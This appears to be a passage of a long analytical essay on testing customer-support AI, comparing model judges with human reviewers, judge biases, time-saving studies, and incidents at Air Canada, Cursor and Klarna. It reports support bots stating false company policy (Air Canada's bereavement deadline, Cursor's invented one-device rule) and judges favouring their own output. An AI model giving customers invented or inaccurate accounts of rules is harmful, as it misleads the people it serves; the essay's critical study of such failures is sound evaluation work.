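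Gupta and Braithwaite describe a wider pattern behind that added instruction. They say newer models fill in fewer gaps in their instructions, so instructions that relied on the old model to fill them stop working. A company that swaps models without changing its instructions may wrongly conclude that the new one is worse. It needs to test the model on its own tasks to notice the problem, and someone has to read the failed conversations to find the missing instruction.

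The later change to Qwen is harder to justify from offline scores. In simulation, Qwen failed to retrieve the required status information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2, the model then in use. Qwen left far fewer conversations incomplete (22.6% against 37.6%), was about equal on card reissues and was slightly better at collecting details. A simple average of the four failure rates would have favoured GPT-5.2, at 17.2% against 20.9%. The team chose Qwen anyway because it judged that it could fix the retrieval failures. It revised the instructions and then measured the gain of 8.82 points in self-service. The separate scores were more useful than their average because they showed the team what to fix.

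### The missing comparison with a public suite

Gupta and colleagues did not test whether a public suite would have predicted the live results as well as their own questions did. A published model score could not have helped with many of the changes, because two versions that both run on GPT-4.1 have the same public score even if only one can reissue a card. The bank could have run each complete version on τ-bench, but the shop and airline tasks there include no lost cards, and the bank's address rules would have been irrelevant to them.

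A public ranking might well have led the team to the right choice between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but it would not have revealed the missing instruction. Gupta and colleagues also did not check whether the judge's original 12-line instructions would have ranked the ten versions just as well as the 80-line ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the analysts' written reasons improved the choice of versions, as opposed to the judge's accuracy on single conversations. Nubank already has the live results, so it could easily find out by running the old instructions on its stored conversations.

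## Voice calls and case notes: model judges compared with human reviewers

At Nubank, three analysts set the standard and the team tuned a model judge to match it. Whether a model can replace the reviewer also depends on how good the human standard is. Two support studies provide evidence on this. The first compares two model judges with three trained annotators, and the second checks both a model judge and ordinary annotators against an expert auditor.

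### Three annotators and two judges on 242 conversations

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, studied spoken conversations at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. The 120 retail conversations were mostly about returns, exchanges and cancellations, and the 122 telecom conversations were about picture messages, lost service and mobile data. The assistant ran with no information about the customer, with a fixed description of the customer, or with a description inferred during the conversation.

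The human annotators and the model judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, applied the same written definitions. The annotators read each voice conversation alongside an ideal version and a text version of the same request, so the conversations were apparently prepared test cases, not ordinary calls. They also traced each speech-recognition error to the point where the assistant recovered. Each case took 24 to 36 minutes, or about 120 hours per annotator for the whole set.

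The table gives average scores on six of the measures. The human figures come from the first annotator alone.

| Measure | Telecom: annotator | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: annotator | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible turns divided by actual turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Share of necessary clarifications requested | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
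| Accuracy on key details, such as order numbers | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Share of irreversible actions confirmed first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Share of goals reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

The model judges' average scores were close to the annotator's on the first two measures, but much higher on whether the assistant reached the customer's goal after mishearing something. Neither judge was closer to the annotator on every measure.

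Human reviewers and model judges differed most on irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan. The score is the share of these actions that the assistant took only after the customer had explicitly agreed, so a higher score means a safer assistant. In telecom, the annotator found nearly all of these actions properly confirmed, while the judges found only about one in five. The other two annotators also gave averages of at least 0.79. These scores suggest that people were more lenient than the judges, although Singh and colleagues conclude that people are stricter about safety.

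Singh and colleagues suspect that the judges misclassify handovers. When a customer's SIM card is locked, passing the case to a person is the correct step, but a judge may mark it as a failure. If so, a company relying on these judges would investigate many sound conversations. If the annotators were wrong instead, customers may be losing services they never agreed to cancel. To find out, someone would have to read the conversations and check whether the customer agreed before each action.

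The human scores also have problems. In one telecom setup, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns to recover from an error. In one retail setup, they put the share of goals reached after a speech error at 20%, 65% and 26%. Some averages for the share of necessary clarifications exceed 1, which is impossible for a share. The third annotator's retail averages are identical to three decimal places in all three setups, so they provide no independent check on differences between the setups.

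### Equal averages, different conversations

Singh and colleagues propose correcting the judges' scores to a human level, separately for each measure and each line of business:

estimated human score = a × judge score + b

The constants a and b come from conversations that people have also scored. In the simplest version, b is zero and a is the human average divided by the judge's average. For confirmed actions in telecom, a is about 5 for GPT-4.1. If a better assistant raised the judge's score from 0.20 to 0.40, the corrected score would be 2.0, which is again impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. Estimating b as well could avoid this, but the study has only three pairs of averages per measure in each business, one for each setup.

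This kind of correction also cannot fix verdicts on single conversations. Suppose a reviewer checks ten plan cancellations, passes the first eight and fails the last two because the customers never agreed to cancel. A model judge fails the first two and passes the other eight. Both have a pass rate of 80%, so the ratio is 1 and no correction seems necessary. Yet they agree on only six conversations, Cohen's kappa is −0.25, and the judge has missed both unauthorised cancellations.

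Singh and colleagues compare only averages, so their close scores on turns and clarifications could hide disagreements like these. They also report correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 between human and judge scores in retail. These are calculated across ten measures and show that measures with high human averages tend to have high judge averages too. Much of the correlation comes from one measure, recovery turns, whose values of around 2 are far above those of the other nine. Without it, the correlations fall to about 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5.

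Even on single answers, a judge's scores can correlate strongly with people's scores without matching them. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and so might have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. In their test of 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

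### 522 case notes and an expert auditor

A model judge can agree with human reviewers and still be inaccurate if the reviewers are wrong. Testing accuracy requires a better standard. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained one from an expert auditor at Airbnb, where a language model writes short notes during a support case so that the next member of staff doesn't have to reread everything. If a note omits a promised refund, the customer may have to ask for it again.

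Annotators and a GPT-4o judge checked the notes for 522 cases. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each note: did it cover the customer's issue, did it include the commitments staff had made, and was it true to the conversation? The human verdict was the majority of three annotation passes. Wu and colleagues then compared the judge's and the annotators' verdicts with the auditor's. In the table, precision is the share of flagged notes that the auditor also failed, and recall is the share of notes the auditor failed that the judge or the annotators also flagged.

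| Question | Reviewer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | Model judge | 97.4% | 94.1% | 59.3% |
| Customer's issue | Annotators | 95.9% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Commitments | Model judge | 96.5% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Commitments | Annotators | 96.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Truthfulness | Model judge | 93.5% | 41.0% | 72.7% |
| Truthfulness | Annotators | 92.9% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

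The judge did better on seven of these nine figures, tied on one, and worked about 15 times faster. Annotators caught slightly more notes that misrepresented or left out the customer's issue.

Nearly all the notes were good. Judging by the percentages, about 27 notes were faulty on the first question, 12 on the second and 22 on the third. A reviewer who passed every note without reading it would have been right about 97% of the time on commitments and 95% on truthfulness, more often than either the judge or the annotators.

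By those implied numbers, the judge caught 39 of 61 faults and the annotators caught 31. On the customer's issue, the judge raised one false alarm and the annotators raised nine. On truthfulness, the judge caught 16 of 22 faults and the annotators caught ten, but each raised at least 20 false alarms. The difference on commitments, seven faults against four, could easily be chance. The study is good evidence that these annotators were no better than the judge overall, and weaker evidence that they were worse.

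The judge may also have had clearer instructions. Wu and colleagues describe the questions as the same for the judge and the annotators, but the judge's version defines a commitment as something staff will do after the conversation and lists exceptions, such as sending a recap. The annotators' guidelines refer only to "follow-up steps". However, under the judge's instructions, a note that mentions no commitment passes, even if it leaves out the only promise in the conversation. This flaw may explain some of the five faults the judge missed on this question.

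Ordinary annotators' verdicts are therefore an unreliable ground truth for these notes, even when three passes are combined by majority vote. If Wu and colleagues had treated those verdicts as correct, every fault that only the judge found would have counted as a judge error. A judge trained to copy the annotators perfectly would miss about half of the faults. The auditor can also be wrong, and because only one person did the audit, there is no estimate of how often.

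### When people agree and are wrong

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested human and model verdicts in the same way, but in education. Three trained people and five models labelled teachers' messages to an AI service, choosing from 72 topics. The people's labels overlapped with each other's by 52% on average but with the models' labels by only 30%, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

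An expert who had taken no part in the labelling then compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the person's labels in 51.5% of them, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, while Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%.

Human annotators sometimes shared a mistake. They agreed fairly well on which messages involved planning an entire lesson, but the expert thought they used that label too rarely. When only the models or only the annotators had applied it, the expert agreed with 56% of the models' uses and 32% of the annotators'. Annotators at a support desk can also share a mistake if they all learned an outdated refund rule from the same trainer. Liu and colleagues relied on a single expert, so another might have agreed with the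 annotators more often.

### Position, length and self-preference

Model judges have systematic errors of their own, though some older findings no longer apply to every model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) cite earlier studies in which judges changed 25 to 50% of their verdicts when the tester swapped the order of two answers. Among the 21 judges they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two positions almost equally often, while the small model Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when asked the same question again, so testers can detect this bias by swapping the answers but not by repeating the test. The bias cannot arise when a judge scores one reply at a time, as in both support studies.

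Studies disagree on whether model judges favour longer answers. Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that they do, while Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the short one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short answers. Both Llama and Gemini had looked unbiased in Norman and colleagues' test. Soumik's method isolates length better, because answers that differ naturally in length also differ in quality.

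Formatting had a larger effect. Four of Soumik's judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted answer 73 to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. A support team could therefore raise its score by adding bullet points to every reply, even if customers don't find them easier to read.

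Self-preference is the hardest bias to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues observed it in 2024 in models that compared news summaries, and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own text. Roytburg and colleagues suspected that many judges were instead choosing badly on questions they could not answer. They replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and found that the judge often voted for that one too. Uncertainty about the right answer accounted for about 90% of the self-preference they measured, though some judges still favoured their own wrong answers.

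Later results on whether models favour their own output also depend on the method. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge choices of story elements, which carry no writing style. The models favoured their own choices only after labels were added saying who had made them, and even false labels changed the scores. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges favoured their own medical answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher in a ranking of eight than the other judges did.

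Model judges can favour their own output even when they answer yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tests for which the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass code that had failed a test if GPT-5 had written the code. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so such errors were rare. On medical conversations, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

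After the audit in the Airbnb study, Wu and colleagues used the GPT-4o judge to compare their own note-writing model with GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.846 for completeness and their model scored 0.842. Self-preference by the judge could explain a lead that small.

Model judges also react to details that should not matter. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts, changing details such as the employee's name or politeness while keeping the substance. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Information about the employee's past performance had the strongest effect, changing up to 16.4% of verdicts. Telling the judge to be fair helped only a little. A company comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore not tell the judge which one is new or how either scored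 last month.

### What to leave to the judge

Model judges come closest to trained people when they have both the evidence and the standard for judging it. Han and colleagues' judges compared each answer with a written reference answer, and at Airbnb the judge could compare the note with the full conversation. Checking whether a note states the customer's problem, or whether a reply contains the correct refund amount, is a similar task.

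Disagreement among human reviewers is a useful warning that a model judge may be less reliable. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a model judge's score for agreement with the five people was 0.93 for yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.63 on a rating scale. The judge's agreement with people fell as they disagreed more with each other. A company can use the judge more freely on questions where its experts agree, provided it has checked that the experts are right.

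Judging tone does not always require a person. In the Alibaba study, Wang and colleagues had people check 500 of the model's ratings of workers' empathy, made on a three-step scale, and 500 of its ratings of customers' mood. They agreed with 95% of the empathy ratings and 87% of the mood ratings. Some errors came from missing context. One customer asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. Without the earlier messages, the model rated the customer as annoyed, while the human raters, who knew the business better, took the question as a neutral request for information.

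Experts are most needed where the correct verdict depends on an unwritten rule or on what someone intended. Liu and colleagues' study included a label for teaching materials adapted to different ability levels. Their expert endorsed 86% of the people's uses of this label but only 27% of the models', because teachers rarely state this purpose outright. Singh and colleagues recommend using model judges for a first pass and people for judging safety and recovery from errors, with several annotators for recovery. Their recommendation on safety is sensible because an unauthorised cancellation is costly, though their averages do not show whether the people or the models were right.

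Having a model judge screen notes first saves expert time but misses some faults. An auditor at Airbnb who read only the notes the judge flagged would have read at most 74 of the 522 notes and seen 39 of the 61 faults. To find any of the other 22, the auditor would also have had to sample notes the judge had passed.

### Why the judge needs rechecking

In Schultzberg's invented example, the judge was less accurate on a new version of an assistant. The voice study may contain a real case. Singh and colleagues measured the share of the assistant's clarifying questions that were necessary. In the first two retail setups, the annotator's average was 0.95 and 0.92 times GPT-5's. In the third, where the assistant received inferred information about the customer, it was 1.93 times GPT-5's, although the judge and the definitions had not changed. A correction fitted to the first setup would have put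 the third setup's score at about half the annotator's, and the company might have rejected a version that its own annotator rated slightly higher.

Changing the assistant's model can also mean that the judge scores text from its own model. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so the judge can change too. Replacing the judge requires a new check on each question, because a model that is good at one kind of judgment may be poor at another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching experts' preferences between answers, but 20th at recognising which answer was objectively correct.

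A policy change can make both the judge's instructions and the labels used to test it outdated. Suppose the shop in the cracked blender example raises its limit for requesting a photograph from €50 to €80. The assistant now correctly refunds the €64 blender without a photograph, but a judge with the old instructions fails the reply. Rerunning the judge on last year's expert labels would not reveal the problem because those labels also follow the old rule. An expert has to relabel the affected cases before the company can test the judge again.

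## An energy broker's email desk: accurate predictions, no time saved

A company can have correct labels and a well-checked judge and still not know whether its system helps anyone. Braun (2026), in *Solving the Task but Not the Problem*, measured both a system's accuracy and its effect on work at the support desk of an energy broker, a company that arranges energy contracts between customers and suppliers. The system labelled incoming emails by topic and urgency and suggested a reply template. It used simple text classifiers, which sort texts into fixed categories, rather than a language model, so we can't use its accuracy to judge current support assistants. But few studies measure both at the same desk, and the reasons correct labels saved so little time can apply equally to correct replies from a language model.

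### Correct labels, mostly "other"

On 259 emails that employees had labelled, the system scored 0.90 for topic and 0.85 for priority. Both figures pool scores for the separate categories, so they are higher than the share of emails with the right label. If a classifier files an email under the wrong topic, it is wrong about two categories but still counts as right about all the others. The system gave 195 emails (75%) the right topic and 79% the right priority.

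In daily use, staff left 86% of the predicted topics and 85% of the predicted priorities unchanged. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since employees have little reason to correct the label on an email they are about to answer. Uncorrected errors may partly explain why the topic figure is higher than the 75% in the test.

Staff spent an average of 3 minutes 19 seconds on an email without the new features and 2 minutes 39 seconds with them, a drop of 20%. But the average fell again, to 2 minutes 25 seconds, when staff went back to working without the features, so the first drop is not good evidence that they saved time. Braun also compared how long urgent and other emails waited for a first contact. This measure suits the urgency label better than time per email, because answering urgent emails first changes the order of the work, not how long each email takes. Braun found no measurable improvement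 in the key operating figures.

Most of the correctly predicted topics could not have saved much time. About 57% of the test emails belonged under "other", which gives an employee almost no information. Of the 195 correct predictions, 133 were "other", so only 62 of the 259 emails (24%) received a topic that was both correct and informative. Braun states elsewhere that the five named topics cover 56% of the broker's mail, so the test set may have contained unusually many "other" emails. With the normal mix, the share of emails with a correct and informative topic would be nearer 31%. Employees also wrote more than half of their replies without any template.

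Something other than correct named topics must have caused most of the 40-second drop between the first two periods. If 24% of emails got a correct named topic and each one saved 30 seconds, the average time per email would fall by only about seven seconds. To explain the whole drop, each correct topic would have had to save 167 seconds, which is longer than an average email took with the features switched on.

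### Before and after, without a control group

Workload is one possible explanation. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) reports online experiments in which participants filled grocery orders that arrived over time. They worked about 20% faster just after seeing a new order arrive, but the burst didn't last, and hiding the queue made no difference to speed over the whole session. A busier period may therefore have shortened handling times at the broker's desk, but Kagan's result doesn't show that such an effect would persist for weeks. Busy periods can also change the mix of requests. *Queue & AI* (2026) gives the example of angrier customers and more complex cases at peak hours, which would lengthen handling times.

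Staff may also have become faster with practice. If practice had reduced handling times steadily, the average halfway between the first and last periods would have been 2 minutes 52 seconds. Staff with the features were 13 seconds faster than that, so the features might have saved that much. But people usually learn fastest at the start, so practice alone could explain all three averages. The periods were also short enough that a week of unusual mail could shift an average by 13 seconds. Braun's result is best read as showing no saving large enough to detect, though there may have been a small one.

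A control group removes much of this uncertainty. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a second Alibaba experiment, from early 2024, in which a language model suggested diagnoses and solutions to human support staff. The company randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new employees to receive the suggestions. Their average chat time fell 5%, from 534 seconds in the four weeks before the change to 508 in the four weeks after. Compared with colleagues without access, the reduction was only 1.1%, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the saving more than fourfold. The second four weeks included Chinese New Year, which may have changed what customers wrote about.

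### The same pattern with GPT-4

Hospitals provide the closest evidence on language models that draft replies for staff to check. At a Dutch university hospital, clinicians tested each version of the instructions on at least 20 old patient messages per category, and six physicians then tried the system for three months. GPT-4 began drafting replies to real patients only after these human reviews. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 919 replies by 100 physicians, who could start from the draft or from a blank page. The table gives medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.

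| | Blank page | Draft partly kept | Draft mostly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 227 | 302 |
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 s | 53 s | 54 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 74 s | 100 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s | 171 s |
| Words sent | 34 | 54 | 37 |

Physicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and their total time differed by only four seconds, which was not statistically significant. This comparison favours the drafts because it leaves out the larger group of drafts that physicians mostly discarded. Replies that used a draft were about 60% longer, though, and patients may have valued the extra detail. Physicians also chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three columns may have differed in difficulty.

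Other hospitals had similar results. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* and concluded that the drafts were comparable in quality to experts' replies. In one live pilot, staff used only 20% of the drafts and reading and writing times did not change, although staff reported less exhaustion and a lower task load. In another, which had a control group, physicians with access to drafts read for longer, wrote longer replies and saved no time on replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, in which time savings were also inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or older models, and newer ones may produce drafts that need less editing, but someone still has to read them.

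### Approving every output

A reviewer at the broker's desk could rightly have approved all 195 correct topics, including the 133 marked "other", without learning whether they saved any time. The reviewer could also approve an accurate, polite draft that takes longer to check than an employee would need to write a reply. Human review in context can establish that an output is correct under the company's rules, but it cannot show whether the output saved time, because the reviewer doesn't see how long the work would have taken without it.

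Suggestions of similar quality can help some employees and hinder others, which a reviewer reading only the suggestions would miss. In the Alibaba experiment, the suggested diagnosis matched the issue the employee finally recorded about equally often for the highest-rated and lowest-rated fifths of employees. Yet access to the suggestions raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest-rated fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. Among the highest-rated employees, those who used the suggestions spent more time in other customers' chats and answered more slowly.

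The gain of 0.81 points is probably too high. These employees' ratings rose by 0.80 points from before to after, so a gain of 0.81 would mean that equally low-rated colleagues without the suggestions barely improved. But people picked for unusually low scores usually do better the next time anyway (regression to the mean). The same tendency would exaggerate the loss among the highest-rated employees.

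Surveying staff takes less effort than running an experiment. Braun asked 19 employees whether they lost time when a topic was wrong, and whether they saw more disadvantages than advantages in topic recognition. Braun then repeated the second question, asking them to assume higher accuracy. Asking the second question both ways is useful for any support desk, because it distinguishes a feature that makes too many mistakes from one that nobody needs.

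People can still misjudge whether a tool saves them time. *More on evaluating impact* (Reiter, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers thought their AI tools were helpful but took 19% longer with them. Programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% is out of date.

### Reiter's case for measuring impact

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, wants researchers to measure real-world impact, by which he means the changes a system in actual use causes in an organisation's key figures. He found such measurements in only 0.1% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. In *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (2023), he describes a trial in which his team sent 2,500 smokers either a letter that a program had tailored to them or other material, and counted how many had quit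 after six months. One of the comparison groups had more quitters than the group with tailored letters, which nobody could have learned from reading the letters.

His main argument is about using quick measures in place of outcomes. Medical researchers can use a blood test in place of a long trial because earlier trials recorded both the test results and the patients' health, so they know how well the test predicts health. In language processing, hardly anyone has measured the outcome, though Nubank's live tests are one of the exceptions, so nobody can say which test scores or reviewers' ratings predict it.

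A reader of Reiter's 2023 article objected that a proper trial is unaffordable in nearly all cases. Developing a drug takes years, so a trial adds relatively little to the cost, but a developer can change a language model's behaviour by rewriting one sentence of its instructions, and will make the next change before a trial of the last one ends. Reiter replied that he does not object to companies choosing versions by sales and profits, but that people who claim to do science should measure meaningful outcomes at least some of the time, if only to check their cheaper measures. In *NLG Evaluation* (2026), he expects most evaluations in 2036 to still use simpler and cheaper methods. The two disagree mostly about how often to measure impact, and the reader is right about small changes of wording.

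Noise adds to the cost. To compare two equally large groups of emails, a tester needs roughly

emails per group = 16 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of handling times and d is the difference to be detected. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If s is three minutes, a saving of 30 seconds takes 576 emails per group, but a saving of seven seconds takes about 10,600. A small trial may settle nothing. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 physicians in Kyoto either checked a model's drafts of discharge summaries or wrote their own. Checking was 59 seconds faster on average, with a 95% interval from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

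Noise can also make a good offline measure look weak. In Schultzberg's main example, offline changes explain 60% of the variation in live changes, but a company that simply compared its records would find only 24%, because both sets of results contain measurement error. It might then discard a useful score. Subtracting the known measurement error from the records corrects for this.

The outcome evidence that companies publish also tends to look better than it should. After Reiter's 2025 paper, several people in industry told him that their employers measure impact but keep the results confidential. He adds that companies are very reluctant to publish negative findings about their own products. Braun's null result is valuable partly because a support desk that reads only published successes will expect too much.

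Before building the system, the broker could have estimated the most time it could plausibly save. It could have counted how many of its old emails fell under the five topics and how many replies used a template, then combined those counts with a guess at the seconds saved per template.

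## Air Canada, Cursor and Klarna: problems that surfaced after launch

Few companies measure the effect of a support system as closely as Braun did at the energy broker. Air Canada and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, learned from customers that an automated reply had misstated company policy. The chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, said fifteen months after a much-praised launch that quality had suffered. The public accounts of these cases don't describe how the companies tested their systems before launch, so we can only infer which test would have caught each problem.

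### A bereaved traveller and a wrong deadline

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of the tribunal that hears small claims in British Columbia, the website's chatbot told Moffatt that the airline had reduced fares for bereaved travellers and that people who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out reductions once the trip was over.

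Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the deadline. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket to Toronto that day and one for the return flight on November 16, applied for the reduction on November 17, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee who had received a screenshot of the chat conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

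Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, though later commentators often call it an AI chatbot. The chat took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply may have been fixed text that someone at the airline wrote.

### Who answers for the chatbot

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and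 that customers had no duty to check one part of it against another.

The tribunal member awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He read the records carefully, but two sums in the decision are each off by C$10, which made the damages C$20 too low.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the decision deserves. Barry Sookman (2024) calls it a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier law on preprogrammed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, considers it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court, but treats the case as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers without submitting them, so a company that prepared its defence more carefully might have done better. Rivers also did not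 have to decide whether a warning beside the chat window would have protected the airline.

He applied a standard of reasonable care, which does not require perfection. A company that can show it regularly checked its assistant's answers against its policies would presumably have a stronger defence, although he did not indicate how much checking is enough.

### One click from the right answer

A reviewer who followed the link to the airline's own policy would probably have caught the mistake, because the policy plainly contradicts the chatbot's reply. Making sure a reviewer sees the reply is harder. Bereavement questions are probably a tiny share of an airline's chats, so a random sample could easily contain none. If the chatbot used prewritten answers, someone could have read each of them once. If it generated its replies, someone could have asked it several questions about each policy page,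 including what happens when a customer applies late.

A model judge should also have managed this if it had the policy page, since such judges compare short texts fairly well. Without the page, it would have had only a polite, specific and complete answer to assess. A public suite would not have helped. The airline tasks in τ-bench follow an invented policy, so a perfect score on them would not show that an assistant describes Air Canada's bereavement fares correctly.

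Outcome measures would have looked good for days, because Moffatt got an answer, bought the tickets and had no reason to ask again. A satisfaction survey right after the chat might well have come back positive. The first visible sign of the fault was a refund application that staff turned down. If the airline had tracked refused refunds in which the customer quoted the chatbot, it could have found the fault after a handful of cases, though the chatbot would already have misled those customers.

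### The login rule that Cursor never had

In April 2025 Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", a bot, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Cursor had no such policy, but the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to eWeek.

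A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and others soon said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. He later wrote on Hacker News that the company had refunded the user and now labelled AI-written support emails. The bot can still invent rules under this change, though the label may lead customers to question them.

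Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot, but the invented rule would have done damage even if they had known. It is unclear how much damage it did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes the cancellations as the reported result of the email, and Goldman does not say how many there were.

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a public page, but a reviewer at Cursor would have searched for the login policy, found nothing, and had to decide whether the rule was false or merely undocumented. Fruitless searches are common, as Stoianov and colleagues found at T-Tech. The reviewer would have caught Sam's email only under a rubric that fails any reply stating a rule without a document to support it.

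Reviewers would probably also have missed the fault because of its timing. Before launch, they could have read thousands of old emails without finding a question about logouts, since the bug did not exist yet. After launch, the affected emails would have been rare, and a weekly sample would have come too late for the customers who had already received them.

A deliberate test had a better chance of exposing the problem. Staff could have described to the bot several made-up faults that no document explained, then checked whether it said it didn't know or passed the case to a person. A public suite can measure something similar. In AlphaEval's procurement tasks, for example, agents usually proposed a purchase even when no option met all the conditions. Such a result would have warned Anysphere about the model, but it would not have measured the bot the company built with its own instructions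 and documents.

A model judge is the most promising check for this kind of fault because it can compare every email with the company's documents before the email goes out. It would have needed the same strict rubric as a human reviewer. It would also have stopped many good emails, and someone would have had to read everything it held back. In the Airbnb study, the judge raised more false alarms about truthfulness than it caught real faults.

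Cursor could have detected the bug from a sudden rise in emails about logouts, perhaps before anyone posted about Sam. The share of cases closed after one reply would have been misleading, because a customer who believes the rule has nothing more to ask and may simply cancel.

### Klarna's first month in figures

Klarna launched its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, at the start of 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the results for the first month. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as they were with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year. Fortune (2024) described the project as an apparent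 success that had already changed how the company hired.

The number of chats measures how much customers used the assistant, not how many chats it finished on its own or how many ended with the right answer. Wrong answers can increase the number of chats. Suppose an assistant resolves 70 of 100 requests and gives the other 30 customers a useless reply. If half of those 30 try again, the assistant has handled 115 chats instead of 100, and the estimate of how many employees it replaces rises accordingly.

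The drop from 11 minutes to two is also hard to interpret. If 700 people each worked 160 hours in the month, they would have had about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. The 11 minutes therefore probably included waiting, or time when an employee was also serving other customers. Customers benefit from a shorter wait, but speed doesn't show whether the answers were right, and Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's Sam would both have done well on it despite giving wrong answers.

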